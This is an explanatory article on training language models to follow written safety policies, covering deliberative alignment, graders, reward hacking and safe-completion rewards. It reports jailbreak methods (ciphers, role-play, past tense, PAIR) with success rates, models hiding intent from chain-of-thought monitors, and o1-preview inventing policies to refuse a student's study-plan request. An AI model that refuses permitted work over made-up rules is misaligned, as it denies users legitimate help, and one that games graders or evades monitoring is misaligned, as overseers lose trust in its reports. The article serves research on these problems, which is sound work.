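# Training language models on written safety policies in the system prompt, and whether they follow them

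## The method, its terms and four things a model could learn from it

Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write safety policies that state in plain language which answers or actions the company allows, requires or forbids. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its policies safety specifications. A developer can simply include the policy at the start of every conversation. It can also train the model on the policy by rewarding answers that comply and withholding the reward from answers that don't.

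A high score in this training doesn't show what the model has learned. It may have learned to use the policy in its prompt, it may have absorbed the rules so thoroughly that it no longer needs the text, or it may have picked up a cruder habit that earns the same reward, such as refusing whenever a topic sounds dangerous. If a developer later edits the policy, only a model that uses the text will change its behaviour. That same model won't behave safely if the developer accidentally leaves the policy out of a prompt, whereas one that has absorbed the rules will.

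### Prompts and policies

A chat model receives a conversation as a list of messages, each labeled with its source. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks these messages by authority. System messages, which OpenAI adds, come first, followed by developer messages, written by whoever builds an application on the model, and then user messages. Text from tools or inside quotations has no authority. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026 (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). Researchers mostly use "system prompt" for any text that a developer or operator places before the conversation, and the model should rank this text above what the user types.

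A system prompt that carries a safety policy can be very short. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) prints two from its experiments. The short one tells the assistant not to answer questions that violate the law, regulations or "your own safety policies". The long one lists about twenty topics, from weapons to gambling to animal cruelty, and asks for brief, polite refusals. The short prompt contains hardly any policy, so a model can obey it only if it already has some notion of what its safety policies are.

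Policies for real products go into more detail. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes two documents from work at OpenAI. A content policy sorts requests into categories, and a behaviour policy assigns each category a type of response: a curt refusal, a gentler refusal (for someone who asks about methods of self-harm, say) or ordinary help. Some categories exist only to mark requests that look dangerous but should be answered, such as a request to classify hateful text. Refusing requests that the policy allows, such as these, is called over-refusal. It breaks the policy just as a harmful answer does, though it tends to attract less attention.

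*PolicyAlign* (2026) formalizes this. For every request, a policy defines a set of acceptable answers, and any answer outside the set is a violation. On harmless requests, the model must also stay useful. Nobody can observe the set of acceptable answers directly, so training has to approximate it using examples, scores, or both.

### Examples, scores and graders

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects example answers and adjusts the model until it reproduces them. In reinforcement learning, the model instead produces its own answers, a grader scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the guide to a service the company is winding down, describes sampling several answers to each prompt, scoring them, shifting the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) towards the high-scoring answers, and repeating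 until the data runs out.

A few lines of code can grade an answer by comparing it with a fixed string, but they can't check a rule such as "refusals should not be judgemental". For safety policies, the grader is therefore usually another language model with all or part of the policy in its prompt. Mu and colleagues found that such graders did better on narrow yes-or-no questions than on a large policy as a whole. They therefore broke the policy into propositions ("the response contains a short apology"), had the grader estimate the probability that each was true, and added a weighted sum of these probabilities to an ordinary helpfulness score. On answers the researchers had labelled by hand, the smallest grader judged the propositions correctly 44% of the time and the largest 94%. This accuracy matters because a model trained against a poor grader learns the grader's mistakes along with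 the policy.

Many current models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI shows users only a summary of it, partly because it may contain reasoning about answers that the rules would forbid. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) describes the common recipe for safety training as supervised fine-tuning on examples that contain both safe reasoning and a safe answer, followed by reinforcement learning in which the reward depends on whether the final answer violates the specification. In the second stage, a model can earn full reward even if its reasoning never refers to the policy.

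### The objective in symbols

Write *x* for the request, *c* for the safety policy and *y* for the answer. The model, with the policy in its prompt, gives each possible answer a probability *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*). The grader returns a score *r*(*x*, *c*, *y*), which in the simplest case is 1 for an answer that complies and 0 for one that does not. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) builds a grader of just this shape: it takes a dialogue, a response and a written set of rules, and returns a safety label together with a reward between 0 and 1 that should reflect how severe a violation is. Training then looks for the model that maximises

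E[ *r*(*x*, *c*, *y*) ] − β · KL( *p* ‖ *p*₀ )

The first term is the expected reward, averaged over the requests and policies in the training set and the answers the model samples. The second is a penalty for drifting from the starting model *p*₀, and β sets its weight. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(*p*/*p*₀) over the answers the new model gives. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as their behavior diverges.

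*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the usual reason for penalizing a model's drift from its starting version. The grader is imperfect, and without the penalty the model may exploit the grader's weaknesses instead of improving, a failure known as reward hacking. The penalty also makes training more stable. Some developers omit it, including Tu and Tu (2026). In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, they trained an agent (a model that acts through tools, such as a computer terminal) to use no more access than its task required. They scored it with fixed checks on what it had done rather than with a model's judgment, which probably left less to exploit.

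Expected reward is an average, so a rare violation barely lowers it. A model that breaks the policy once in ten thousand answers loses one ten-thousandth of the available reward, even if that one answer does great harm. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that safety is not merely another reward term, because a violation can be both rare and catastrophic, and a smooth numerical penalty may not capture this.

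### Where the policy stands

The letter *c* in the formula covers several options, because a developer can put the policy text in any combination of four places.

A developer can include the policy in the prompt that generates example answers, then use those answers for supervised fine-tuning. *Compliance2LoRA* (2026) uses a prompt that puts the policies after the user's question, asks for reasoning that cites the relevant passages, and tells the model to think of the policies as its memory and not as input from the user. This instruction is useful because a developer may delete the policy from the examples before training, as OpenAI does in the method introduced in *Deliberative alignment* (2024). Reasoning that mentioned "the policy you gave me" would then refer to something no longer in the example. Deleting the prompt and training on the answers it produced is a form of context distillation,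 in which a model learns to behave without a prompt as it does with it.

The model's own prompt can also include the policy during reinforcement learning. *RSafe* (2025) does this with a guard model, a classifier that judges whether content breaks a safety policy. Each training prompt contains the content and a set of policies, and the guard model gets the full reward only if it reasons in the required format and reaches the correct verdict. Tu and Tu also trained their agent with a long prompt containing many reminders about unnecessary access.

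The policy can also go in the grader's prompt, and sometimes it appears only there. In the worked example in OpenAI's fine-tuning guide, the grader's prompt contains the entire security policy of a fictional company, while the model under training receives just a question such as "Do you have a dedicated security team?" The model can therefore learn about the policy only through the scores. In symbols, the reward is still *r*(*x*, *c*, *y*), but the model is *p*(*y* | *x*).

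Finally, the policy can be in the prompt after release, when people use the model. An operator might run a children's tutor and a crime-fiction workshop on the same model, with different rules for each. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024) gave models written safety configurations in the system prompt, with worked examples but no further training, and found this insufficient once the configurations became complex. Models have improved since then, so the finding may not hold for the best of them, but it explains why researchers started training models to follow such policies.

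These choices limit what a model can learn. If the policy never appears in the model's prompt during training, the reward cannot train the model to read one. If the same policy appears in every training prompt, the model can earn the reward whether or not it reads the policy.

### Four learners and a lock

For example, a developer might start with a model that answers questions about how to pick locks by default. The developer writes a safety policy that forbids lock-picking instructions but allows discussion of the history of locks, puts it in the system prompt, and runs reinforcement learning on questions such as how to open a pin tumbler lock without the key. Refusals score 1 and instructions score 0. By the end of training, the model refuses every time, but it could have learned at least four different things that would produce this behavior.

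The *policy reader* refuses because the text in its prompt forbids the answer. This is policy-conditioned behaviour, which changes when the content of the policy changes. The *triggered refuser* has learned to refuse help with lock-picking whenever the prompt contains a safety policy, whatever that policy contains. The *internaliser* has learned the rule itself and applies it with or without the text. The *cautious refuser* has learned to refuse anything to do with locks. The table shows how each behaves in the training case and three others, with the history question asked under the original policy.

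| Learner | Lock-picking question, policy forbids it | Lock-picking question, policy permits it | Lock-picking question, no policy | History of locks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy reader | Refuses | Answers | Answers | Answers |
| Triggered refuser | Refuses | Refuses | Answers | Answers |
| Internaliser | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Answers |
| Cautious refuser | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

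Training covered only the first column of answers, where all four learners earn a reward of exactly 1. The penalty for drift does not favour the policy reader, which has changed least overall, because training computes the penalty only on the training prompts. Suppose that the starting model refused the lock-picking question 5% of the time. For a reward of 1 or 0, the best trade-off between reward and drift multiplies the odds of a refusal by e^(1/β). With β at 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, and the refusal rate rises from 5% to 99.9%. The calculation is the same for all four learners and does not depend on how they answer under permissive policies, with empty prompts or about the history of locks.

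More training on the same questions does not help either. Common algorithms compare each sampled answer with the average of its group, which for Tu and Tu was eight attempts at each task. When all eight answers are refusals that score 1, none is better than the average, so the reward stops changing the model, which stays whichever learner it had become. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) starts from the expectation that reinforcement learning, applied to a model that mixes several conditional behaviours, will select the one with the highest expected reward on the training tasks. Here all four behaviours earn the same reward, so the result depends on the habits of the starting model, the earlier fine-tuning, or chance.

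This is a small case of what researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states that two goals can produce indistinguishable behaviour in training and different behaviour outside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the standard example. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot, and when they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot and ignored the coin. Language models make the same kind of mistake. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct option in every training question was A, so rewarding correct answers also rewarded choosing A, and the models learned the position. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended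 reasons, and lists this among the reasons why the company's released models do not fully match its specification.

The developer of the lock-picking model could train on more of the cases in the table. Rewarding answers to history questions would select against the cautious refuser. Rewarding answers under a permissive policy would select against every learner except the policy reader. *AdaGuard* (2026) varies the policy in a guard model's training data in this way, changing its permissions, conditions, thresholds or exceptions while keeping the interaction being judged the same.

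### Removing the policy and swapping it

Two comparisons recur in the research on this question. A removal test compares the model's behaviour with and without the safety policy in its prompt. A swap test gives the model the same request under two policies that require different answers. For the lock-picking model, the removal test compares the forbidding policy with an empty prompt, and the swap test compares it with the permissive policy.

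Neither the removal test nor the swap test is enough alone. Each learner in the table differs from the one below it in a single column. The removal test separates the triggered refuser from the internaliser but not from the policy reader, since the policy reader and the triggered refuser both start to answer once the policy is removed. Only the swap test separates those two. The swap test cannot distinguish an internaliser from a cautious refuser, which requires the harmless question about history.

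Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, show how much the results of the two kinds of test can differ. They ran three models as judges of whether content broke a supplied list of rules. When they removed the whole list, accuracy fell by 12 to 20 points and the models defaulted to a verdict of "safe", which suggests that they had been using the rules. Then they removed only the rule that a piece of content violated, so that the correct verdict changed from "unsafe" to "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model built specially to judge content by whatever rules it receives, did so in only 36%. In most cases it still judged content unsafe when no remaining rule forbade it, which is close to what the triggered refuser does. Li and colleagues conclude that the specialised training had eroded the ability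 to reason about policies. That may be right, but the models differ in size as well as in training, and comparing DynaGuard with its own starting model would be a better test.

The starting model matters for the removal test too. If the lock-picking model already refused such questions before training, it would still refuse them without the policy, and a careless tester would wrongly conclude that training had made it internalise the rule. A tester can avoid this mistake by running the untrained model on the same prompts. Tu and Tu made that comparison with the reminders in place. On 500 tasks kept out of training, their trained agent finished 98.48% of its attempts safely, compared with 64.36% for the untrained model. Both had the same instructions, so the instructions alone cannot explain the trained agent's score. A removal test needs the same comparison without the policy.

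A swap test can also mislead. A model could pass the lock-picking version by spotting the word "forbid" without understanding the rest of the policy. And once a developer has trained a model on swapped policies, success on similar swaps is weak evidence that it follows the policy it is given, for the same reason that success on the original question was. Developers can instead test with a held-out policy, one that did not appear in training, preferably with different wording and a different kind of rule.

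A real model may be a mixture of the four. It might refuse the lock-picking question 99% of the time under the forbidding policy, 40% under the permissive one and 25% with no policy, which would suggest a policy reader with a partly internalised rule and some sensitivity to the mere presence of a policy. The mixture can also vary by subject. *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents* (2025) trained models to follow policies that were no longer in the prompt, then put altered rules back into the prompt to test whether the models would adapt. Its full training method handled the altered rules better than the alternatives tested, so internalising one policy does not rule out reading another.

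Developers do not always want a policy reader, either. OpenAI ranks its rules by authority, and no system prompt can override those at the top, which cover matters such as help with weapons of mass destruction. If an operator's policy permitted that kind of help, a policy reader would be wrong to comply, and the internaliser's refusal would be correct. Anyone running a swap test therefore needs to decide beforehand which rules a prompt may change.

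## Deliberative alignment, in which the policy is shown and then removed

In December 2024 OpenAI published deliberative alignment, the method it had used to train o1 and its other o-series reasoning models to follow its safety policies. OpenAI puts a safety policy in the system prompt while a model produces training examples, then deletes the policy from those examples. The finished model has to follow the policy without seeing it in the prompt.

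In the terms of the lock-picking example, OpenAI wanted an internaliser. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024), who developed the method, wanted a model that recalls the text of the rules and reasons from it, so that it would be "right for the right reasons". They blamed the failures of earlier safety training on making models answer at once, however hard the case, and infer the rules from large sets of labelled examples.

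### One request through the whole procedure

The procedure begins with a reasoning model that OpenAI has trained only to be helpful, with no safety data. Each training request has a safety category. For example, a question from someone who runs a pornographic website and wants a payment method that the police can't trace would fall under illicit behaviour.

OpenAI inserts the part of its policy that deals with illicit behaviour into the system prompt, above the request. The helpful-only model then writes a chain of thought and an answer. Because the model can see the rules, it usually discusses them in its reasoning, for example that running such a site may be legal, but the user wants to evade the police and the policy forbids helping with that, so the answer should be a short refusal. No human writes or labels the chain of thought or the answer.

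Next, a grader that also has the policy scores the reasoning and the answer, and OpenAI keeps only the examples that score well. This should remove examples whose reasoning misreads the rule or whose answer explains how to hide the money.

OpenAI then removes the policy from the system prompt and fine-tunes the model on many examples, each containing the request, reasoning that refers to a policy, and an answer that complies with it. If *z* is the chain of thought, and *x*, *c* and *y* are still the request, the policy and the answer, the examples come from *p*₀(*z*, *y* | *x*, *c*), whereas fine-tuning raises *p*(*z*, *y* | *x*). The second probability is not conditioned on the policy, but *z* still refers to it. A model that sees only the question about payments can't reproduce this reasoning reliably unless it has learned roughly what the policy contains. This extends context distillation,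 because the model learns to reproduce the content of the missing prompt as well as its effect on the answer.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model receives the request without the policy, reasons, and answers. The grader still has the policy and scores the result, so the policy affects this stage only through the scores. If the model explains how to hide the payments, it gets a low score.

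OpenAI illustrates the result with a disguised version of the same request. The user sends it in ROT13, a cipher that moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet, and asks for a plain-text reply that doesn't reveal the decoded message. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the message, identifies the user's wish to avoid the police, and writes "Let's check the policy". It recalls the policy from training, concludes that the policy rules out the request, and notes that the encoding is probably a trick. It then refuses in a single sentence.

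### What the grader sees of the reasoning

When the grader filters examples for fine-tuning, it reads the chain of thought, because the reasoning is a large part of what the examples teach. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI shows the grader only the request and the final answer. If the reward depended on the reasoning, the model could raise its score by writing more presentable reasoning. It might learn to leave a bad intention out of the chain of thought and still act on it, which would make the chain of thought useless for monitoring.

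The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* compares this to a history teacher who graded pupils on their written reflections about how they had done their homework. The pupils wrote that they had sought out primary sources when they had actually used Wikipedia.

However, hiding the reasoning means that nothing in the second stage checks whether the model still recalls the policy correctly or whether its answer follows from what it recalled. A model could keep mentioning the policy while learning to answer on some other basis, and the reward would be the same.

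The filter may matter mainly when the conversation format differs between training and testing. A pseudonymous forum commenter, williawa, who has run deliberative alignment experiments, reports that without the filter, the generated reasoning still mentions the relevant parts of the policy 80% to 90% of the time, and a model trained on this reasoning does so about as often. But when training used single questions and testing used longer conversations, the model cited the policy about 50% of the time it was relevant, compared with 90% with the filter. This is an informal account with no details of the models or the number of trials, so the figures are rough. They suggest that a model can recall a policy less often when the conversation format changes, which would be less of a problem if the policy were in the prompt.

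### How o1 behaved

OpenAI's system card for o1 (2024), which describes the model's training and safety tests, compares the o1 models with GPT-4o, an earlier model that answers without a long chain of thought. An automated grader checked whether answers broke OpenAI's policy and whether the models answered harmless requests. The tests included a standard set of requests and a challenging set, which OpenAI wrote after its models had nearly mastered the standard one. OpenAI also used the most toxic examples from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

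| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard set, answers that comply with policy | 99% | 99.5% | 99% | 100% |
| Standard set, harmless requests answered | 91% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| Challenging set, answers that comply with policy | 71.3% | 93.4% | 93.2% | 92% |
| WildChat, answers that comply with policy | 94.5% | 97.1% | 95.7% | 98% |
| XSTest, harmless requests answered | 92.4% | 97.6% | 94.8% | 94% |

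These scores are from 2024, and OpenAI has long since replaced the models. The largest gain is on the challenging set, where violations fell from about 29% of answers for GPT-4o to 8% for o1. Greater caution alone doesn't explain the gain, because it would have lowered o1's score on XSTest, where o1 did slightly better than GPT-4o. o1 also answered 96% of harmless requests that included images, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, although the share of answers to image requests that complied with policy fell from 99% to 96%.

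OpenAI also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to break its rules. On a public benchmark called StrongREJECT, it scored how safely each model responded to the 10% of attack techniques that worked best for each forbidden request. The o1 models did much better than GPT-4o on this harsh measure. OpenAI also compared o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and reported that o1 improved on both jailbreak resistance and over-refusal. This is the paper's central result, because safety training usually improves one at the expense of the other.

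It is unclear how much of o1's improvement over GPT-4o is due to deliberative alignment. The two models differ in far more than their safety training, and a model that can reason will probably spot more tricks whatever rules it has learned. According to OpenAI's system card, o1 also inherited the company's earlier refusal training. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, a generally favourable post about the method's results on chatbot safety, Zvi points out that the jailbreaks in the tests were designed against models without this training. Attackers would switch to methods aimed at the chain of thought.

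Guan and colleagues also found that the training carried over to unfamiliar requests, such as encoded text and requests in foreign languages, even though the safety examples were all in English. A model that had only learned to refuse when it saw alarming English words wouldn't recognize them in ROT13. But once o1 has decoded the message in its chain of thought, those words appear in plain English, so its refusal is stronger evidence that reasoning helps than that the remembered policy does.

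### Remembering a rule that nobody wrote

A model that relies on memory can get the policy wrong. OpenAI prompted GPT-4o to look for deception in about 100,000 answers that o1-preview had given to artificial ChatGPT requests. GPT-4o flagged 180 of them. In 91 of those, o1-preview had invented a policy and then deliberately withheld information to comply with it.

One user, for instance, wanted a study plan for an application to a Chinese university. In its chain of thought, the model reasoned that universities warn applicants against using AI to cheat and that a finished text would amount to "doping", so it refused. OpenAI had no rule against this. Invented policies turned up in only 0.09% of the answers, but the monitor was looking for deception, not memory errors, so it may have missed cases in which the model misremembered a rule without seeming dishonest. If the policy is in the prompt,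 a tester can at least check the model's account of a rule against the text.

Deliberative alignment also doesn't train a model to obey whatever instructions it finds in its prompt. OpenAI taught o1 that separately, using examples in which system, developer and user messages conflicted. o1 did better than GPT-4o on some tests of this but not all. When the system message told the model to act as a maths tutor and not give away a solution, o1 resisted users' tricks 95% of the time, compared with 33% for GPT-4o. When developer and user messages contradicted each other, o1 followed the developer 78% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-4o. But when the system message banned a phrase and a developer message tried to trick the model into writing it, o1 resisted only 70% of the time, compared with 82% for GPT-4o. Recalling rules from training and following rules in the prompt seem to be different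 skills.

### Leaving parts of the training out

Guan and colleagues trained again with one stage omitted to learn which stage produces the good behaviour. They concluded that fine-tuning on the filtered reasoning gives the model a strong starting point, and that reinforcement learning then refines the reasoning. On this account, neither stage can replace the other.

*STAIR* (2025) reports an outside attempt to reproduce the fine-tuning stage, without the reinforcement learning, on several openly available reasoning models, most of them built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Before the training, most of these models complied even with simple harmful requests. The researchers combined 25,000 safety-related prompts with policies that o1-preview had drafted and people had organised, asked each model to reason from the policies, and trained it on the results. The models then refused straightforward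 harmful requests more often, but jailbreaks still worked.

The missing reinforcement learning may explain this, but so may the small models or the home-made policies. The filter also differed, because the researchers kept only the examples in which the model refused. Training on these teaches a model that thinking about a policy ends in a refusal, which encourages over-refusal and gives it no practice at telling which requests the policy allows. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes the unsafe behaviour that remains after training to the base model.

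### Why plain refusals fail on unfamiliar attacks

The results so far don't show whether the policy text itself helps or whether any reasoning would have the same effect. In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked why plain refusal training, in which a model learns to answer "I'm sorry" to harmful requests, fails against attacks not seen in training. They trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on up to 5,000 harmful requests with refusals, mixed with 30,000 ordinary requests. The models refused direct harmful requests almost every time, but often complied when the same kind of request was presented as a role-play, in a cipher, in the past tense ("how did people use to make...") or with a persuasive argument.

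Wang and colleagues first tested whether the models were capable of resisting such attacks. They sampled up to 128 answers to each attack and counted only the best one. Attack success fell by 60% on average, and they concluded that the models knew enough about safety but failed to use that knowledge consistently.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. If one safe answer in 128 is enough to pass, a model that refuses at random 3% of the time will pass about 98% of the time (1 − 0.97¹²⁸). A high score with many samples shows that the model can produce a refusal, but not necessarily that it recognises the danger.

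Their analysis of the models' internal activations is more informative. They start from a standard bound on how well a trained system copes with new data:

ε_test ≤ ε_train + *d* + λ

Here ε_test is the error on unfamiliar attacks, ε_train is the error on the kind of request used in training, *d* is the distance between the model's internal representations of the two kinds of request, and λ is an error that no training of this model can remove. Refusal training makes ε_train small. But Wang and colleagues found that the model's representations of disguised attacks lay among those of harmless requests, far from the direct harmful requests it had learned to refuse, so *d* stayed large. As a shortcut, the model had learned to identify harmful requests by their bluntness.

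Their remedy resembles deliberative alignment without the reinforcement learning. They put written guidelines in front of each harmful request, had GPT-4o produce reasoning and a refusal, kept the examples whose reasoning followed the guidelines, and removed the guidelines before fine-tuning. Unlike a content policy, the guidelines described *how* to think: take more steps, reflect on them, score them for safety from 0 to 1, and base the final answer on the score. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded when the model gave its single most likely answer.

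| Attack | 8B, refusals only | 8B, reasoning | 70B, refusals only | 70B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful request | 3.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Role-play prompts | 45.5 | 4 | 70 | 4 |
| Cipher | 58 | 0 | 94.5 | 0 |
| Past tense | 50 | 17 | 40 | 19 |
| Persuasion | 92 | 44 | 72 | 38 |

The two models in each pair were trained on the same harmful requests, so comparing them isolates the effect of the reasoning much better than comparing o1 with GPT-4o does. More refusal data didn't reliably help either. Increasing the harmful examples from 800 to 5,000 raised the success rate of role-play attacks on the refusal-trained 8B model from 31.5% to 45.5%. A guideline about how to think was enough to produce most of the gain, so much of the benefit of deliberative alignment may come from the thinking rather than the policy.

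The reasoning also has to control the answer, but a model can correctly judge a request to be harmful and still comply. When Wang and colleagues left out the instructions to reflect and to score, role-play attacks succeeded 30% of the time on their small training set, hardly better than with plain refusals. In one example, the model noted that planning a violent protest was illegal and harmful, then explained how to plan one. Another version, told to reflect and score but not to act on the score, rated its own draft 0.0 for safety and gave the harmful answer anyway. Adding the instruction to act on the score cut the success rate from 11% to 4.5%.

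In the PAIR attack, another language model rewrites the prompt until the attack succeeds. It succeeded against the reasoning-trained models 68% of the time at 8B and 58% at 70B. Wang and colleagues found that most of the successful prompts invented roles or scenarios, so they wrote a new guideline about roles and put it before each request, with no further training. The success rates fell to 14% and 4%. With the same guideline, the rate for the refusal-trained 8B model stayed at 96%, and the rate for the 70B one fell only from 94% to 84%. The models that had learned to reason from guidelines no longer in the prompt were thus better at using a new guideline placed there. The researchers wrote this guideline after seeing the attacks, so the drop probably overstates its effect, but both kinds of model received the same text.

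The researchers tested usefulness on coding, mathematics and tool use, which wouldn't show whether a model refuses harmless questions about alarming subjects. Two methods that act on a model's internal representations also resisted persuasion better. Persuasion succeeded 2% to 4% of the time against them, compared with 26% against a reasoning-trained version of the same starting model.

### The comparison with Constitutional AI

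Astral Codex Ten describes deliberative alignment as "constitutional AI + chain of thought". In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model judges and improves answers against a list of written principles, and the developer trains on the results. Both methods start from a written text and use AI for the judging that human labellers used to do.

OpenAI replies that the two methods differ in which model sees the policy text. In Constitutional AI, the principles help produce the training labels, but the model is trained only on the labels, so it learns which answers are better without learning the principles themselves. In deliberative alignment, the fine-tuning examples include reasoning that contains the policy's content, so the model can later recall a rule and apply it to a case that no label covered. OpenAI's earlier rule-based rewards resemble Constitutional AI in this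 respect, because the policy reaches the model only as a score.

The distinction is real, but it applies to only half of the procedure, because in the reinforcement learning stage of deliberative alignment the policy is again visible only to the grader. The distinction therefore matters only if the reasoning learned in fine-tuning survives that stage and affects the model's answers. To test this, one could train two copies of a reasoning model with the same requests, answers and rewards, where one copy's reasoning cites the policy and the other's never mentions it. The model in the guidelines experiments was fairly close to the second copy, and it did well. But those experiments can't show how such a model would handle a rule that common sense doesn't supply, such as a company's particular line between discussing a crime and giving advice about it, where knowing the text ought to help most.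 williawa takes an intermediate view, that the policy gives the model concepts that help it understand why an answer scored well.

Zvi worries instead that the method teaches a model only to comply with rules. Thinking about the rules will help a model avoid mistakes if it shares the developer's intentions, but if it doesn't, Zvi argues, deliberative alignment "only helps it to do the wrong thing", since harmful conduct that no rule forbids goes unchecked. Guan and colleagues partly concede this, writing that more capable models could develop goals their developers never intended. Researchers have since used the same method with rules against scheming. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) adds worked cases to the rules so that models don't adhere rigidly to a narrow list.

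### From refusals to safe completions

In August 2025 OpenAI changed the reward. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains why, using two requests to o3. OpenAI had trained o3, a successor of o1, by deliberative alignment to either comply or refuse. Both requests asked for the same electrical details of a circuit that sets off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. One was worded like an engineering exercise, and o3 answered it in full. The other began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", and o3 recalled a rule about instructions for weapons and refused.

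In the reasoning that Yuan and colleagues print for the engineering version, o3 treats the request as a technical calculation and never refers to the policy. This is a weakness of removing the policy from the prompt, since the model applies a remembered rule only when something in the request leads it to recall that rule. But o3 may also have learned exactly what OpenAI taught it. Under the policy at the time, whether to refuse depended on whether the prompt seemed to seek advice on wrongdoing, and a dry technical question didn't.

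The new method keeps the fine-tuning procedure, with the policy shown and then removed, but the examples now end in one of three ways: a direct answer, a "safe completion" that gives only general and non-operational guidance, or a refusal that suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, two graders look at the request and the final answer, again without the reasoning. One gives a safety score *s* between 0 and 1, which falls with the severity of any violation. The other gives a score *h*, also between 0 and 1, for helpfulness. An answer can earn a high *h* by doing what the user asked or by helping in some other way, for instance by suggesting a lawful alternative. The reward is the product:

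*r* = *h* · *s*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a curt refusal of the fireworks question scores *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.1, for a reward of 0.1. Advice to consult the manufacturer's data sheet and work under a licensed technician might score *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.6, for a reward of 0.6. The full circuit details score *s* = 0, so they earn nothing however helpful they are. Under the old reward, the curt refusal could have earned full marks rather than a tenth of them, so a cautious model would have had no incentive to offer more help.

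The product also differs from the sum used in rule-based rewards, where a large helpfulness score can in principle make up for a violation. Multiplication prevents this for severe violations but not for mild ones. An answer with *s* = 0.8 and *h* = 0.9 earns 0.72, more than the fully compliant advice. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as helpfulness within strict policy constraints, but with this formula a small violation can raise a model's reward if the safety grader marks it leniently.

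OpenAI tested safe-completion training on two pairs of models. One pair was experimental and differed only in safety training, which made it a cleaner comparison than the other pair, the released models o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differed in many respects. Each model answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, four times each. In the experimental pair, safe-completion training improved safety on "dual-use" prompts, where the user's intention is unclear. It left safety roughly unchanged on benign and malicious prompts, apart from a small decline on malicious prompts about illicit activity. From o3 to GPT-5 Thinking, the share of safe answers rose by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and by 10 on malicious ones.

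Helpfulness also rose, by more than a point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts in the experimental pair. Some of this gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a plain refusal a 1, so a model that has learned to add alternatives must score higher. The human evaluation is better evidence. Between three and five reviewers compared the models' answers to each of 2,000 prompts, without seeing OpenAI's policy. In the experimental pair, they judged 90% of the answers safe after safe-completion training and 87% after refusal training. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained answer more helpful in 30%. Because the reviewers applied their own standards, these results support the claim that safe-completion answers are safer and more useful, but don't directly test whether they follow the policy.

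When the newer models gave unsafe answers, those answers tended to be less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, a grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The experimental pair showed a similar shift, which makes it more likely that the new reward contributed. This shift addresses a problem with the simple 0-or-1 reward, which penalizes a slightly indiscreet answer as much as a complete recipe.

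OpenAI changed the policy along with the reward. Its old rule on illicit behaviour depended on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new rule depends on whether the answer would "materially lower the barrier" to harm, so the model may describe car thieves' common methods in general terms but should still refuse someone who says they intend to blow up a building. Part of the difference between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking may therefore come from improvements to the rules rather than from the model following them more closely.

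Guan and colleagues expected OpenAI's policies to keep changing, and argued that training models to follow the current ones precisely would build the skill of aligning models with any policy. That skill belongs largely to the developer. The model memorises only one version of a policy, and to replace that version by the same method, OpenAI has to generate new examples, filter them and train again.

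## Assistants trained to answer under whatever policy they are given

A developer can change a policy without retraining the model by keeping it in the prompt and editing it there. The model then has to use whatever policy it is given. The developer can teach it to do this by varying the policy during training, so that the right answer to the same request changes with the policy.

### What a prompt achieves without training

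Training a model to follow a written policy is only worthwhile if it works better than just putting the policy in the prompt. In an experiment for a Harvard course on AI safety, a student gave safety instructions to two reasoning models with 8 billion parameters: DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, which had little safety training, and RealSafe-R1-8B, which had been trained extensively with a method modelled on deliberative alignment. The student wrote a minimal prompt of a few sentences, a list of eight principles, and about thirty lines of specific rules. The student then tested both models on 200 toxic requests and 200 harmless ones that sound suspicious, using every combination of these prompts and no prompt at all.

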